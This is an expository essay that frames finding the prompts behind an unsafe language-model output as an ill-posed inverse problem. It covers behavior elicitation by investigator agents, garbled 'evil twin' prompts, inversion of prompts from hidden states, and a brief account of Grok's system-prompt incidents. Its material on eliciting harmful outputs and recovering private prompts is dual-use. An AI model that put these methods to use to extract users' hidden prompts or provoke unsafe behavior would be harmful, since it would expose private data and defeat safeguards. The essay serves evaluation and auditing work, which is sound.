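# Recovering which prompts cause a behavior as an ill-posed inverse problem

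## What is being asked when we look for the prompts behind a behavior?

A large language model is a program that reads a piece of text, the prompt, and writes a continuation. Running it forward is easy, since anyone with access can type a prompt and see the response. People who test models for safety often face the reverse task. Suppose an evaluator has only a response, in which a customer-service chatbot explains how to take over a stranger's bank account, and wants to know what would make the model write it. Mathematicians call the task of inferring a process's input from its output an inverse problem. Another example is working out how warm each part of a metal bar was an hour ago from its temperatures now.

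An inverse problem can go wrong when no input fits the observation, when many inputs do, or when a small change in the observation greatly changes the answer. How badly these problems affect the search for prompts depends on what the evaluator observed and exactly what they want to find out.

### From a prompt to an output

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model gives every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "So long and thanks for", the word "all" is likely and "of" is not. To write a response, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

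The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts writing, and most of it may come from someone other than the user. Developers generally put a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets the model's role and tone, before the user's words. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long, by Jurafsky and Martin's count.

Inside the network, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the token's hidden state. The model predicts the next token from the state at the last position alone, as Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. From that state it computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Jurafsky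 and Martin give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. If "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, their probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all", so the same model with the same prompt produces the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" turns up 44% of the time. Most systems sample, often with a temperature setting that divides the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding.

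The forward map is the function from the prompt to the model's output. Each of these stages gives a different map, because the output can be a hidden state, a set of probabilities or a piece of text. Text holds the least information about the prompt, because under greedy decoding any other prompt that gives "all" the highest score yields the same token, whatever the remaining scores are. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that answers "Bogota". A reader might guess from this answer that the prompt asked for the capital of Colombia, and they expected the scores behind a single token to hold far more detail about the prompt than the text.

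Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens during sampling, every prompt has some chance, usually tiny, of producing the evaluator's unsafe response. Asking which prompts *could* have produced it therefore rules out none of them. We have to ask instead which prompts make the response likely, and someone has to decide how likely is enough.

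### Identification, search and characterization

Requests to "find the prompt" conflate three questions. The first, identification, is which prompt actually went into the model. It has one right answer, even if the evidence doesn't reveal it, and attempts to find that answer are usually called prompt inversion. The second, search or behavior elicitation, is whether any prompt at all makes the model produce the output. One working prompt is enough to show that such prompts exist, but even a thousand failed attempts don't quite prove that there are none. The third, characterization, is what all the prompts that produce the output look like and how ordinary they are.

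*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) includes a harmless example that shows how search, identification and characterization differ. The prompts "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" and "The quick brown fox jumps" both make the target phrase "over the lazy dog" very probable. For search, either prompt is enough. For identification, at most one is correct, and the phrase alone gives little help in choosing between them. For characterization, they belong to separate families, one that works by repetition and one that works by continuation. This distinction becomes serious when the target is harmful, because a model that repeats a threat when told to is less worrying than one that produces one in the middle of an ordinary conversation.

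Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, write the collection down formally. For a target response y it contains every prompt x with

S(P(· | x), y) ≤ ε,

where P(· | x) is the model's distribution over responses to x, S compares that distribution with the target, and ε is a tolerance. This is the solution set, which mathematicians also call the preimage of y. (Suhail and colleagues describe S as a similarity measure. With the inequality pointing this way it has to behave as a distance, small when the match is good.) Both S and ε are choices. Counting shared tokens gives one solution set and comparing meanings gives another, so two teams can study the same response and correctly report different prompts.

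These questions are easy to confuse, even in careful work. Suhail and colleagues present their method as near-exact reconstruction of the prompt, which is identification, but their definition accepts any member of the solution set. Success rates on different questions also can't be compared directly. Morris and colleagues recovered 27% of prompts exactly from one model's probabilities, where only the original prompt counted as a success. Li and colleagues reached a 100% success rate in eliciting harmful behaviors from another model, on part of a standard test set, but any prompt that worked counted.

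An evaluator deciding whether a model is fit for release mostly needs search, usually with a limit on which prompts count. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes one such limit for agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. The method is to start from an ordinary task, identify a harm that could plausibly arise during it, and change the user's instruction as little as possible to make that harm more likely. A prompt found this way is evidence about normal use, while a string of gibberish tokens would show only that some input can produce the behavior.

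Auditors have a harder job, because they must judge whether the behavior is gone after the developer reports blocking the prompt that the evaluator found. Retesting that prompt proves very little, since blocking "Repeat after me" does not block the quick brown fox prompt. The auditor needs to characterize the solution set, or at least sample it well. Suhail and colleagues similarly suggest recovering many different prompts for one undesirable response, so that developers can curtail them together.

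An incident investigator needs to identify the prompts that actually caused the behavior, and the best way is to look in the logs, which avoids the inverse problem altogether. Logs can contain user messages, prompts and instructions (*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, 2026). *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep such records and give investigators access on request, because public incident databases depend on voluntary reports and usually lack the sensitive material. There is more to record for agents, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) lists the state of the agent's memory, its tools and their versions, and the messages it exchanged with other agents, any of which may have shaped what it did.

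We have to infer prompts from outputs when nobody kept a record of the prompts, or when the record's owner will not share it. The amount of output available varies. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes an attacker who sees one output from a user's hidden prompt from an attacker who can query a web service repeatedly and collect many outputs from the same system prompt.

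In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues trace this to a change in the system prompt, so an investigator with only the users' messages would have missed the cause. The cause can be unclear even when the record is complete. After a separate episode that July, xAI had Grok's full instructions but still did not know which of them were responsible. According to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2025), it ran ablations, removing or altering parts of the instructions and observing the effect. It concluded that three passages were responsible, including one that told Grok to reply "just like a human". Because xAI already had the prompt, it only needed to run the model forward.

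### Hadamard's conditions

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed if it was "possible et déterminé", possible and determined. Latz (2019), in *On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems*, gives the modern reading of that phrase as three conditions:

1. Existence: the problem has a solution.
2. Uniqueness: it has only one.
3. Stability: the solution depends continuously on the data, so that small enough changes in the data make only small changes in the solution.

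A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. Stability matters in practice because data are rarely exact, and Latz argues that nobody should trust an estimate that changes a lot when the data barely change.

The three questions about prompts depend on different conditions. Search depends only on existence. Identification also needs uniqueness, because if two prompts lead to exactly the same observation, no method can tell from that observation which one was used. Characterization means finding the whole set of solutions. Exactly one such set always exists, even if it is empty, so the only remaining question is whether it changes greatly when the target or the tolerance changes a little.

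Noise alone can keep an inverse problem from having a unique solution. Latz shows that an inverse problem with at least two candidate inputs is ill-posed whenever the noise in the observation can take any value, because some value of the noise would explain the gap between any candidate's output and the data. Much the same difficulty arises with sampled text, since almost any prompt can yield almost any response by chance.

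Instability is easier to see with numbers. Take the two equations

x₁ + x₂ = 2
x₁ + 1.001·x₂ = 2.001

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 0.001·x₂ = 0.001, so the solution is (1, 1). If a slightly different measurement gave 2.002 instead of 2.001, subtraction would leave 0.001·x₂ = 0.002, and the solution would be (0, 2). A change of 0.001 in the data changes each unknown by 1, a thousand times as much. On a graph, the equations are two nearly parallel lines, so shifting one slightly moves their crossing point a long way.

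Strictly speaking, this system is well-posed, because it has one solution and that solution varies continuously with the data. But the solution varies so steeply that the system is called ill-conditioned, which causes much the same practical trouble for someone with imprecise data. The point (0, 2) satisfies the first equation and misses the second by only 0.001. Anyone who accepts errors of that size has to accept (1, 1), (0, 2) and every point on the line between them. If 1.001 is replaced by exactly 1, the lines become parallel and the problem is ill-posed, because it has no solution when the second equation's right-hand side is 2.001 and infinitely many when it is 2.

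Text changes by whole tokens, so stability has no meaning for prompts until we define "a small change in the data."

### From network inversion to elicitation

Researchers inverted neural networks decades before anyone tried it on a chatbot. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, credit the first iterative algorithm to Williams, and independently to Linden and Kindermann. It holds the trained network fixed and repeatedly adjusts the input until the output matches the target. The input it finds depends heavily on the starting point. Rossen (1990), in *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks*, replaced the search with a formula and a rule for picking one inverse where several exist. Lu and colleagues called the problem ill-posed because many inputs usually produce the same output.

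In 2023, Morris and colleagues extended inversion to language models by training a second model to reconstruct the prompt from next-token probabilities. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) used the probabilities from several steps of generation and in one case raised the rate of exact recovery from 17% to 60%. The same year, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, for almost all settings of a standard model's parameters, different prompts give different hidden states at the last token.

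In 2025, Li and colleagues trained "investigator" models to propose prompts that elicit a given target response. They connected the training objective to Bayesian inference, which weights each prompt by both how plausible it is as text and how probable it makes the response. *BayesPrompt* (2026) takes the Bayesian approach further by sampling from a probability distribution over the questions that could lead to a given answer.

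## What does a well-posed answer mean when prompts are text?

Hadamard's conditions come from physics, where the unknown usually varies smoothly, like the temperature along a metal bar. Prompts are strings of tokens, and a model accepts only a finite number of such strings. This makes stability, the third condition, almost automatic, so an evaluator learns very little from finding that it holds.

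### Continuity comes for free

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Suppose the forward map is injective, so that different prompts always give different outputs, and the evaluator sees the output exactly. Because there are finitely many outputs, the smallest gap between any two is greater than zero. Changing the data by less than this gap cannot turn one possible output into another, so the answer cannot change either, which is all that continuity requires.

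A continuous, injective map has a continuous inverse on any compact set, and every finite set is compact. This general rule goes back to Andrey Tikhonov, and Koch, Rüland and Salo prove it in *On instability mechanisms for inverse problems* (2020). A stronger guarantee is available for prompts because two different strings of tokens always differ by at least one token. For unknowns that stay a minimum distance apart, a lemma in *Inverse problems on low-dimensional manifolds* (2020) gives Lipschitz stability, meaning that the error in the answer is at most a fixed constant times the error in the data.

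But the Lipschitz constant can be enormous. Stefanov and Uhlmann (2008), in *Linearizing non-linear inverse problems and an application to inverse backscattering*, warn that stability is trivial when the set of possible unknowns is "too small". Researchers in physics often obtain Lipschitz stability by assuming that a limited number of parameters describe the unknown. The constant then typically grows exponentially with that number, as Liimatainen, Salo and Trad (2026) note in *Improved stability of low Fourier modes in inverse problems for potentials*.

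An inverse can be continuous and still be hard to compute. For hidden states, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) argues that injectivity guarantees a single correct answer and that the difficulty lies in finding it efficiently. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, therefore counts a model as invertible only if the inverse can be found with a feasible amount of computing, about 24 hours on one H100 chip. The small language models in Badger's tests fail this standard. A network trained to reconstruct 512-token passages from their final hidden states got only about 5% of the tokens right.

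### How much error an answer can survive

A useful stability condition has to give numbers. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, defines two for the map F from prompts to hidden states. The first is the separation margin, the smallest distance between the hidden states of any two different prompts s and s′:

m = min ‖F(s) − F(s′)‖

Let m be the smallest distance between the hidden states of any two prompts. If the observed hidden state is off by less than m/2, it is still closest to the true prompt's state, so picking the nearest prompt gives the right answer. A larger error can move the observation closer to another prompt's state and lead to the wrong prompt.

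von Strauss proves that the same limit applies when the map itself changes, for example because an engineer rounds the hidden states to save memory. Changes smaller than m/2 keep all the prompts distinct, while a slightly larger one can merge the closest pair by moving both to their midpoint. Rounding each of d coordinates to the nearest multiple of a step δ moves a state by at most √d·δ/2. Any step smaller than m/√d is therefore safe, which for a model with 4,096 coordinates means a step smaller than m/64.

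The second number is the lower Lipschitz or co-Lipschitz constant, which takes into account how different the prompts are:

α = min ‖F(s) − F(s′)‖ / d(s, s′)

Here d(s, s′) is the number of positions at which the two prompts have different tokens, so their hidden states are at least α apart for each token that differs. If the observation is off by at most r, any two prompts that fit it have states within 2r of each other and therefore differ in at most 2r/α tokens. With r = 0.02 and α = 0.01, they differ in at most four tokens. An investigator can use the margin to check whether the recovered prompt is exactly right, and α to limit how many of its tokens can be wrong if it isn't.

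For prompts of K tokens, α lies between m/K and m, so it is positive whenever the map is injective. But both α and m can be tiny. Koch and colleagues trace instability to compression, in which a map squeezes many distinguishable inputs into a small region of outputs, and a similar counting argument applies to prompts. If all the hidden states lie within a distance R of the origin, at most (1 + 2R/m)^d of them can be at least m apart. With d = 4,096 coordinates and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, m must be below 0.16R for prompts of 1,000 tokens. For prompts of 10,000 tokens, it must be below 10⁻¹¹R, so telling every pair of prompts apart would require measuring the hidden state to about one part in a hundred billion.

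The closest pairs may well be gibberish, and ordinary prompts may be much easier to separate, so each margin holds only for a particular set of prompts. Restricting the set to readable English can raise the margin, but *Notes on unique continuation properties for Partial Differential Equations* (2023) points out that any such restriction adds prior information. Testing only a sample can also overstate the margin, because the minimum over some of the pairs can't be smaller than the minimum over all of them. von Strauss measured margins on 100,000 texts, a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. Multiplying every hidden state by ten also multiplies the margin by ten without making prompts easier to recover, so von Strauss divides the margin by the average length of the hidden states.

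### Choosing the distances

Counting the positions where two prompts differ is sometimes a poor way to compare them. Inserting a word at the start shifts every later token, so the prompts can differ at almost every position. Edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions, would count this as a single change. Neither measure tracks meaning. Adding "not" can reverse a request with one edit, and a faithful paraphrase may share hardly any tokens with the original.

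The choice of distance can determine whether a problem is well-posed. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) gives the example of finding a function's slope from its values. A tiny but rapid ripple in the values changes the slope a lot, so the problem is ill-posed if distance measures only the gap in values. If distance also includes the gap in slopes, the ripple is no longer small and the problem becomes well-posed. In physics the application usually determines which distance is right, but for prompts the evaluator has to choose.

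An evaluator could cheat by choosing distances that make inversion look stable. Stefanov and Uhlmann observe that every linear injective problem is stable under some choice of distances. Defining the distance between two outputs as the distance between the prompts behind them, for example, would make inversion look perfectly stable whatever the model did. The distances have to be reasonable on independent grounds, and the evaluator should fix them before looking at the results.

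For outputs, one common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) use in *Prompts have evil twins*. If P and Q are the distributions over responses y that two prompts produce, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y)).

It is zero only when the distributions are identical. Total variation is easier to interpret, because it is the largest difference between the probabilities that two prompts give to the same set of responses. If a grader marks each response as harmful or harmless, the two prompts' rates of harmful responses can't differ by more than the total variation.

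By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 0.02 limits the difference in how often two prompts produce harmful responses to 10 percentage points. Melamed and colleagues give this inequality as one reason for using KL divergence, but the divergences they report are too large for it to be of much use. One of their closely matched pairs has a divergence of 4.3, which gives a bound of 1.47, and total variation can never exceed 1. Two prompts can therefore count as functionally similar in their study and still differ greatly in how often they produce a particular harmful response.

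Total variation distance can also hide large relative differences in rare behaviors. Suppose one prompt elicits a harmful response with probability 0.001 and another with probability 0.01. The total variation distance between their distributions of harmful/harmless verdicts is only 0.009, so the prompts look almost the same. But over a million requests, the first would produce about 1,000 harmful responses and the second about 10,000. An evaluator who cares about rare harms should compare ratios or logarithms of probabilities.

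The evaluator also has to say what might change. The output changes when the model samples another response to the same prompt, the grader changes when someone rewords its instructions, and the model changes when the developer updates it. A result can hold under one of these changes but not another. Melamed and colleagues took 100 garbled prompts optimized on the open model Vicuna and tried them on other models. GPT-4 judged whether the responses answered the original prompts, and gave the top rating to 75 of them on Gemini Pro but only 36 on Claude 3 Haiku.

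### Four invented prompts

Suppose, for example, that a bank's chatbot can receive only four prompts, and the target behavior is explaining how to take over a stranger's account. Each prompt's prior probability is its share of users' messages.

| Prompt (invented) | Prior | Probability of the target output |
|---|---|---|
| A: a plain request for the instructions | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| B: a paraphrase of A | 0.35 | 0.001 |
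| C: a role-play in which the chatbot is a fraudster | 0.0499 | 0.20 |
| D: a garbled string of tokens | 0.0001 | 0.90 |

The solution set contains every prompt that makes the target probable enough. For a threshold τ, it is

X_τ = {x : P(target | x) ≥ τ}.

This fits Suhail and colleagues' definition, with −log P(target | x) as the distance and ε = −log τ as the tolerance. A threshold of τ = 0.10, for example, gives a tolerance of about 2.3.

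At a threshold of 0.0005, all four prompts are solutions. At 0.01 only C and D are, at 0.50 only D is, and at 0.95 none are. The solution is unique only for thresholds above 0.20 and up to 0.90, and in that range it is D, the garbled string that almost nobody sends.

In physics too, requiring an exact match can rule out every answer, because data with errors may not correspond to any possible input, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' article *Ill posed problems* explains. *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009) therefore looks for a solution that reproduces the data only to within the experimental error. Physicists can base their tolerance on measurement error, but an evaluator's threshold depends on how much harm is acceptable.

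The threshold also affects how reliably evaluators can determine the solution set. An evaluator who samples 100 responses to C will get 20 harmful ones on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The sample will meet a threshold of 0.10 99.8% of the time, but a threshold of 0.20 only 54% of the time, so two careful teams using the higher threshold could easily report different solution sets for the same chatbot.

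Maximum likelihood chooses the prompt that makes the observed output most probable. Here it chooses D, even though D makes up only one message in 10,000. Real searches behave similarly. Melamed and colleagues sampled 100 responses to a known prompt and searched for the prompt that made those responses most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the estimated KL divergence from the original. For "Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI", the search returned a garbled string with a divergence of 4.3, closer to the original by this measure than a fluent guess by GPT-4, which had a divergence of 14.0. Taking the priors into account can change which prompt is chosen, or give every prompt a posterior probability.

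When several prompts score almost equally well, the one that ranks best can change with the sample. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) describes an experiment on networks that predict sequences of zeros and ones, a setting small enough to check every possible prompt up to a given length. Many prompts near the best one had almost the same KL divergence, close to zero. When prompts could have at most five symbols, the prompt that ranked best on the sampled data was mostly the true best one. When prompts could be longer, it moved further from the true best one, even in the most reliable setting.

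### When two prompts count as one answer

Prompts A and B make the target equally probable, so an investigator couldn't distinguish them with any number of harmful/harmless verdicts. If the difference in wording doesn't matter, the investigator can put them in one equivalence class, a group of prompts that count as the same answer. Koch and colleagues mention this option for physical problems in which several related solutions fit the data equally well.

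Suppose one of the four prompts is hidden inside a service that an investigator can rerun many times to estimate the target's probability. The margin between the classes {A, B}, {C} and {D} is 0.199, the gap between 0.001 and 0.20, so any estimate that is off by less than half of this, about 0.1, identifies the right class. The margin between individual prompts is zero because A and B give the target the same probability. Separating them would take a richer observation, such as the hidden states that Nikolaou and colleagues studied. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend their proof of injectivity to the model's full output probabilities.

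In physics too, an inverse problem can become stable when we try to recover less detail. Liimatainen and colleagues study how to recover an unknown quantity inside a region from measurements at its boundary. They prove that when the probing waves have a high enough frequency, the coarse features can be recovered with a stability constant that does not grow with the number of features. Similarly, we may be able to recover a prompt's family even when we can't recover its exact wording.

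Closeness in target probability is not enough to sort prompts into classes. If three prompts have target probabilities of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 and the tolerance is 0.05, the first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first does not match the third. The evaluator therefore has to draw the boundaries. Classes that are too broad make uniqueness meaningless, since putting every prompt into one class would always give a unique answer. For an auditor, a sensible class is a group of prompts that the same fix would block, which puts Li and colleagues' repetition and continuation prompts in separate classes.

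With the distances, threshold and classes fixed, Hadamard's conditions apply to the three questions as follows. The numbers come from the invented example.

| Question | Existence | Uniqueness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification: which prompt went in? | Holds if the true prompt is among the candidates and the tolerance covers the error. | Holds only if the observation separates the candidates. Verdicts separate {A, B}, C and D, but not A from B. | The class is correct while the error stays below half the margin, about 0.1. |
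| Search: does any prompt work? | Depends on the threshold. D works up to 0.90, and nothing works above it. | Not needed. | The yes-or-no answer is fragile only for thresholds near 0.90. |
| Characterization: what are all the prompts that work? | The set always exists, though it may be empty. | There is one set for each choice of candidates, distance and threshold. | The set changes when the threshold crosses 0.001, 0.20 or 0.90. |

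## Do a model's hidden states or full probabilities determine the prompt?

A hidden state is a list of a few thousand numbers. There are good reasons to doubt that it could identify a prompt, because several parts of a transformer, the network behind most current language models, discard information. Normalization, for example, typically subtracts the average of its inputs, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) produce the same output. Attention, which brings information from earlier tokens into later ones, takes weighted averages, and many different sets of numbers have the same average.

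These losses concern arbitrary lists of numbers, but a model receives only tokens, each of which has one fixed list of numbers, its embedding. According to Badger, transformers are invertible if the input must consist of real tokens, but not if any numbers can serve as input. In the latter case, an input that someone finds by adjusting numbers freely need not resemble the original at all.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove the second claim for decoder-only transformers, the standard design, in which each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The model must have a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Its initial parameters must come from a random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, for every pair of prompts s and s′,

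s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ),

where r(s; θ) is the final-layer state of the last token when a model with parameters θ reads s. In other words, the map from prompts to last-token states is almost surely injective.

### Why collisions have probability zero

A collision is a pair of different prompts with exactly the same state. To see why collisions are unlikely, imagine a model with a single parameter θ that gives one prompt the state θ and another the state θ². The two collide only if θ = θ², so θ must be 0 or 1. If θ is drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that it is exactly 0 or 1 is zero. The proof extends this reasoning to models with billions of parameters.

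The proof first shows that the hidden state is a real-analytic function of the parameters, meaning that near any point a convergent power series describes it exactly. Sums, products, exponentials and divisions by nonzero quantities preserve this property, and a transformer consists of such operations. For two fixed prompts, the squared distance between their states is therefore analytic too. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area. The proof does not cover networks that use the ReLU function, max(0, x), which is not analytic because it is zero for every negative x but not for positive x. This matters little for current models, because all 18 that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, use analytic functions instead.

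To show that the distance is not zero everywhere, we need only one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts. If the prompts end in different tokens, we can give those tokens different embeddings and switch off the rest of the network, so that the last token's embedding passes straight through. If the prompts differ in length, we can do the same with position embeddings, which encode where each token is in the prompt. If they differ only at an earlier position, we can set one attention head to put almost all its weight on the first mismatch and copy the information there to the last position. Each pair of prompts therefore collides only on a set of parameters with measure zero. Since there are finitely many pairs, the union of these sets also has measure zero.

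Training could in principle undo this by moving many starting points onto a collision. Suppose a one-parameter model has the loss θ²/2, whose gradient is θ. A gradient step of size 1 sends every θ to θ − θ = 0, so a random start always ends at 0. A step of size 0.5 sends θ to θ/2, so different starting points stay different.

For a full transformer, the corresponding check uses the Jacobian determinant of the gradient step, which measures how much the step stretches or shrinks volume around each point. The determinant is itself analytic, so it is enough to find one point where it is not zero. When all parameters are zero, the eigenvalues that Nikolaou and colleagues calculate give a determinant of

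(1 − η²‖w‖²)^d.

Here η is the step size, d is the number of coordinates in a hidden state, and w is the difference between the uniform distribution over tokens and the training target. The length of w is less than 1, so any step size below 1 makes the determinant positive. One step from a random start therefore has probability zero of producing a collision, and the same argument applies to each later step.

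von Strauss extends the result to every layer and to smooth optimizers such as Adam, but not to training that clips weights or gradients or uses low-precision updates. These are common practices, so the guarantee describes an idealized version of how developers train large models.

Exceptions can also be built by hand, by giving two tokens identical embeddings. Prompts that differ only by swapping one of these tokens for the other then have identical hidden states. Ordinary training can come close to this. *TIDE* (2026) reports that rare tokens, which get little training signal, tend towards small and noisy embeddings. In a Llama-type model with a billion parameters, some pairs of sentences that differed by one token had very similar states in all but the last few layers. The theorem rules out exact equality but does not set a minimum distance between states.

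The theorem also concerns only uniqueness, not whether a given hidden state has a prompt that produces it. Prompts produce a finite number of isolated points in a space with thousands of dimensions, so almost certainly no prompt produces a hidden state chosen at random. An evaluator who starts from an unsafe response doesn't have the hidden states that led to it and can't make them up. The theorem therefore helps with identification, where a real prompt produced the data, but helps little with behavior elicitation.

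### Recovering the prompt one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the model's hidden states. It requires the weights and the hidden states at every position in one layer.

The state at the first position depends only on the first token. If the vocabulary is a, b and c, SIPIT can run the model on each token and see which gives the observed state. If a matches, it runs the model on aa, ab and ac, compares their second states with the observed one, and continues to the end of the prompt. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most a million such tests, while trying every prompt would take about 10⁹⁴.

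SIPIT usually needs far fewer tests, because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. It replaces the unknown token's embedding with a vector it can adjust freely, uses the gradient to bring the predicted state closer to the observed one, and then tries the tokens whose embeddings are nearest to that vector. The gradients affect only the order of the tests, so a poor guess slows the search but doesn't change the answer.

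The method tolerates some noise. Let π be the true tokens before a given position and h(π, v) the state at that position if the next token is v. The local margin is

Δ = min ‖h(π, v) − h(π, v′)‖,

taken over all pairs of different tokens v and v′. If the error in the observed state is below Δ/2 at every position, SIPIT recovers the whole prompt with probability one. This is the half-margin rule from the previous section, applied only to prompts that share a prefix, so the local margin is never smaller than the margin over all prompts. The condition has to hold at every position because SIPIT builds each guess on the tokens before it, and one mistake gives all the later tests the wrong prefix. An investigator who does not know the margin can start with a strict tolerance and loosen it only when no token matches.

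Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. About 90 were meaningful sentences and the rest were random tokens. SIPIT recovered all 100 exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour, and an adaptation of HardPrompts, an older gradient-based method, recovered none. SIPIT also exactly recovered 150 prompts of 100 tokens each. A third of these prompts were random tokens, and they were the quickest to recover.

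*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, a study from July 2026, shows how much recovery depends on the details of the search. Its method also works from left to right on GPT-2 Small and needs the states at every position. SIPIT tests real tokens throughout the search, but this method finishes adjusting the free list of numbers before looking for a matching token among the nearest candidates. With 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidates per token, it exactly recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, the rate was 97.5% on 200 prompts. The study attributes the improvement to the wider choice of candidates, but the extra steps also helped, since doubling them while keeping 2,000 candidates gave about 84%.

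On the same 100 prompts, the new method reached 96% accuracy at its best setting, while SIPIT reached 100%. SIPIT was also 47 times as fast, taking 0.65 seconds per token compared with 30.6. Since SIPIT recovered every prompt, the new method's failures came from its search, not from ambiguity in the hidden states.

Those failures mostly involved very common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their embeddings lie in a crowded region, where a small error in the search leads to the wrong neighbor. The embeddings of names, technical terms and digits are further apart, and the method rarely got these tokens wrong. The details a user would most want to keep private are therefore among the easiest to recover.

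An investigator who has stored hidden states but no text log could also check whether a recovered prompt is reliable by running it through the model and comparing the resulting states with the stored ones. In the July 2026 study, the total error stayed around 10⁻¹¹ for correct recoveries, but for failed ones it was about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of the prompt.

Recovering the prompt from the last state alone is much harder. The theorem guarantees that this state identifies the prompt, but the searcher has no separate observation to confirm the first token before guessing the second. A wrong first guess might show up only after the searcher has guessed every other token. Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient method for future work, and the later studies do not provide one. The July 2026 method uses every position, von Strauss measures distances without attempting recovery,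 and Badger's trained network recovered very little from final states.

### How far apart the states are

Whether a prompt can still be identified under noise depends on the margin, which can only be estimated from samples of prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and The Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons per model. They found no collisions in any model or layer. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer. The paper gives two different figures for the final layer, 0.62 and 1.27, but both are far above its collision threshold of 10⁻⁶.

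Five billion comparisons are weaker evidence than they sound, because texts drawn at random rarely differ by just one word, and the smallest distances are probably between texts that do. A second test compared such near-duplicates. It added every token in the vocabulary to each of the 10 prompts whose states were closest together, then compared all the results that shared a prompt. For Gemma-3-1B, which has about 262,000 tokens, this gives 34 billion pairs per prompt and more than 343 billion in total. (The paper gives the same total for GPT-2 Small, but that model's smaller vocabulary yields only about 13 billion.) Again there were no collisions. Because the pairs share a prefix, this test also measures the local margins that SIPIT relies on, but only for 10 prefixes.

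Prompts that lead to the same next word can still have clearly different hidden states. Another test put each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages in front of the words "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The models' next word was always "dog", but the closest two final-layer states were 3.5 apart in Mistral-7B and 6.2 apart in Llama-3.1-8B. Someone could therefore tell these prompts apart by their exact hidden states, but not by the next word.

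Rounding reduces these distances, and its effect depends on whether the weights or the states are rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 4 bits and found no collisions, and SIPIT still recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts in each of two such models. But rounding the weights produces a slightly different model that can still compute its states precisely. Rounding the states themselves (activation quantization) tests more directly how much noise can be added before the prompt can no longer be identified.

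von Strauss ran that test on Llama-3 and Qwen models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, drawing prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts. There were no collisions at the models' normal 16-bit precision or with states rounded to 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

Von Strauss acknowledges that the rounding scheme was crude. It uses one step size for a whole layer, based on the layer's largest coordinate, R. With 4 bits, the range from −R to R has only 15 steps, so every coordinate smaller than R/15 in magnitude becomes zero, and a few unusually large values can erase the detail in all the others. A separate scale for each coordinate might well produce fewer collisions. Still, the results agree with the safe step size of m/64 from the previous section, where m is the separation margin. With 8 bits, the step is small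 enough if R is below about 2m. With 4 bits, R has to be below about m/8, and the layers that break this condition are the ones where von Strauss found collisions.

Longer prompts may also be harder to tell apart. Von Strauss estimated the co-Lipschitz constant, the smallest distance between two states per differing token, for prompts of 16 to 512 tokens. The estimates fell as prompts got longer, especially in the larger models, and von Strauss concludes that the models compress long prompts more. The estimates use the lowest 1% of sampled pairs rather than the true minimum.

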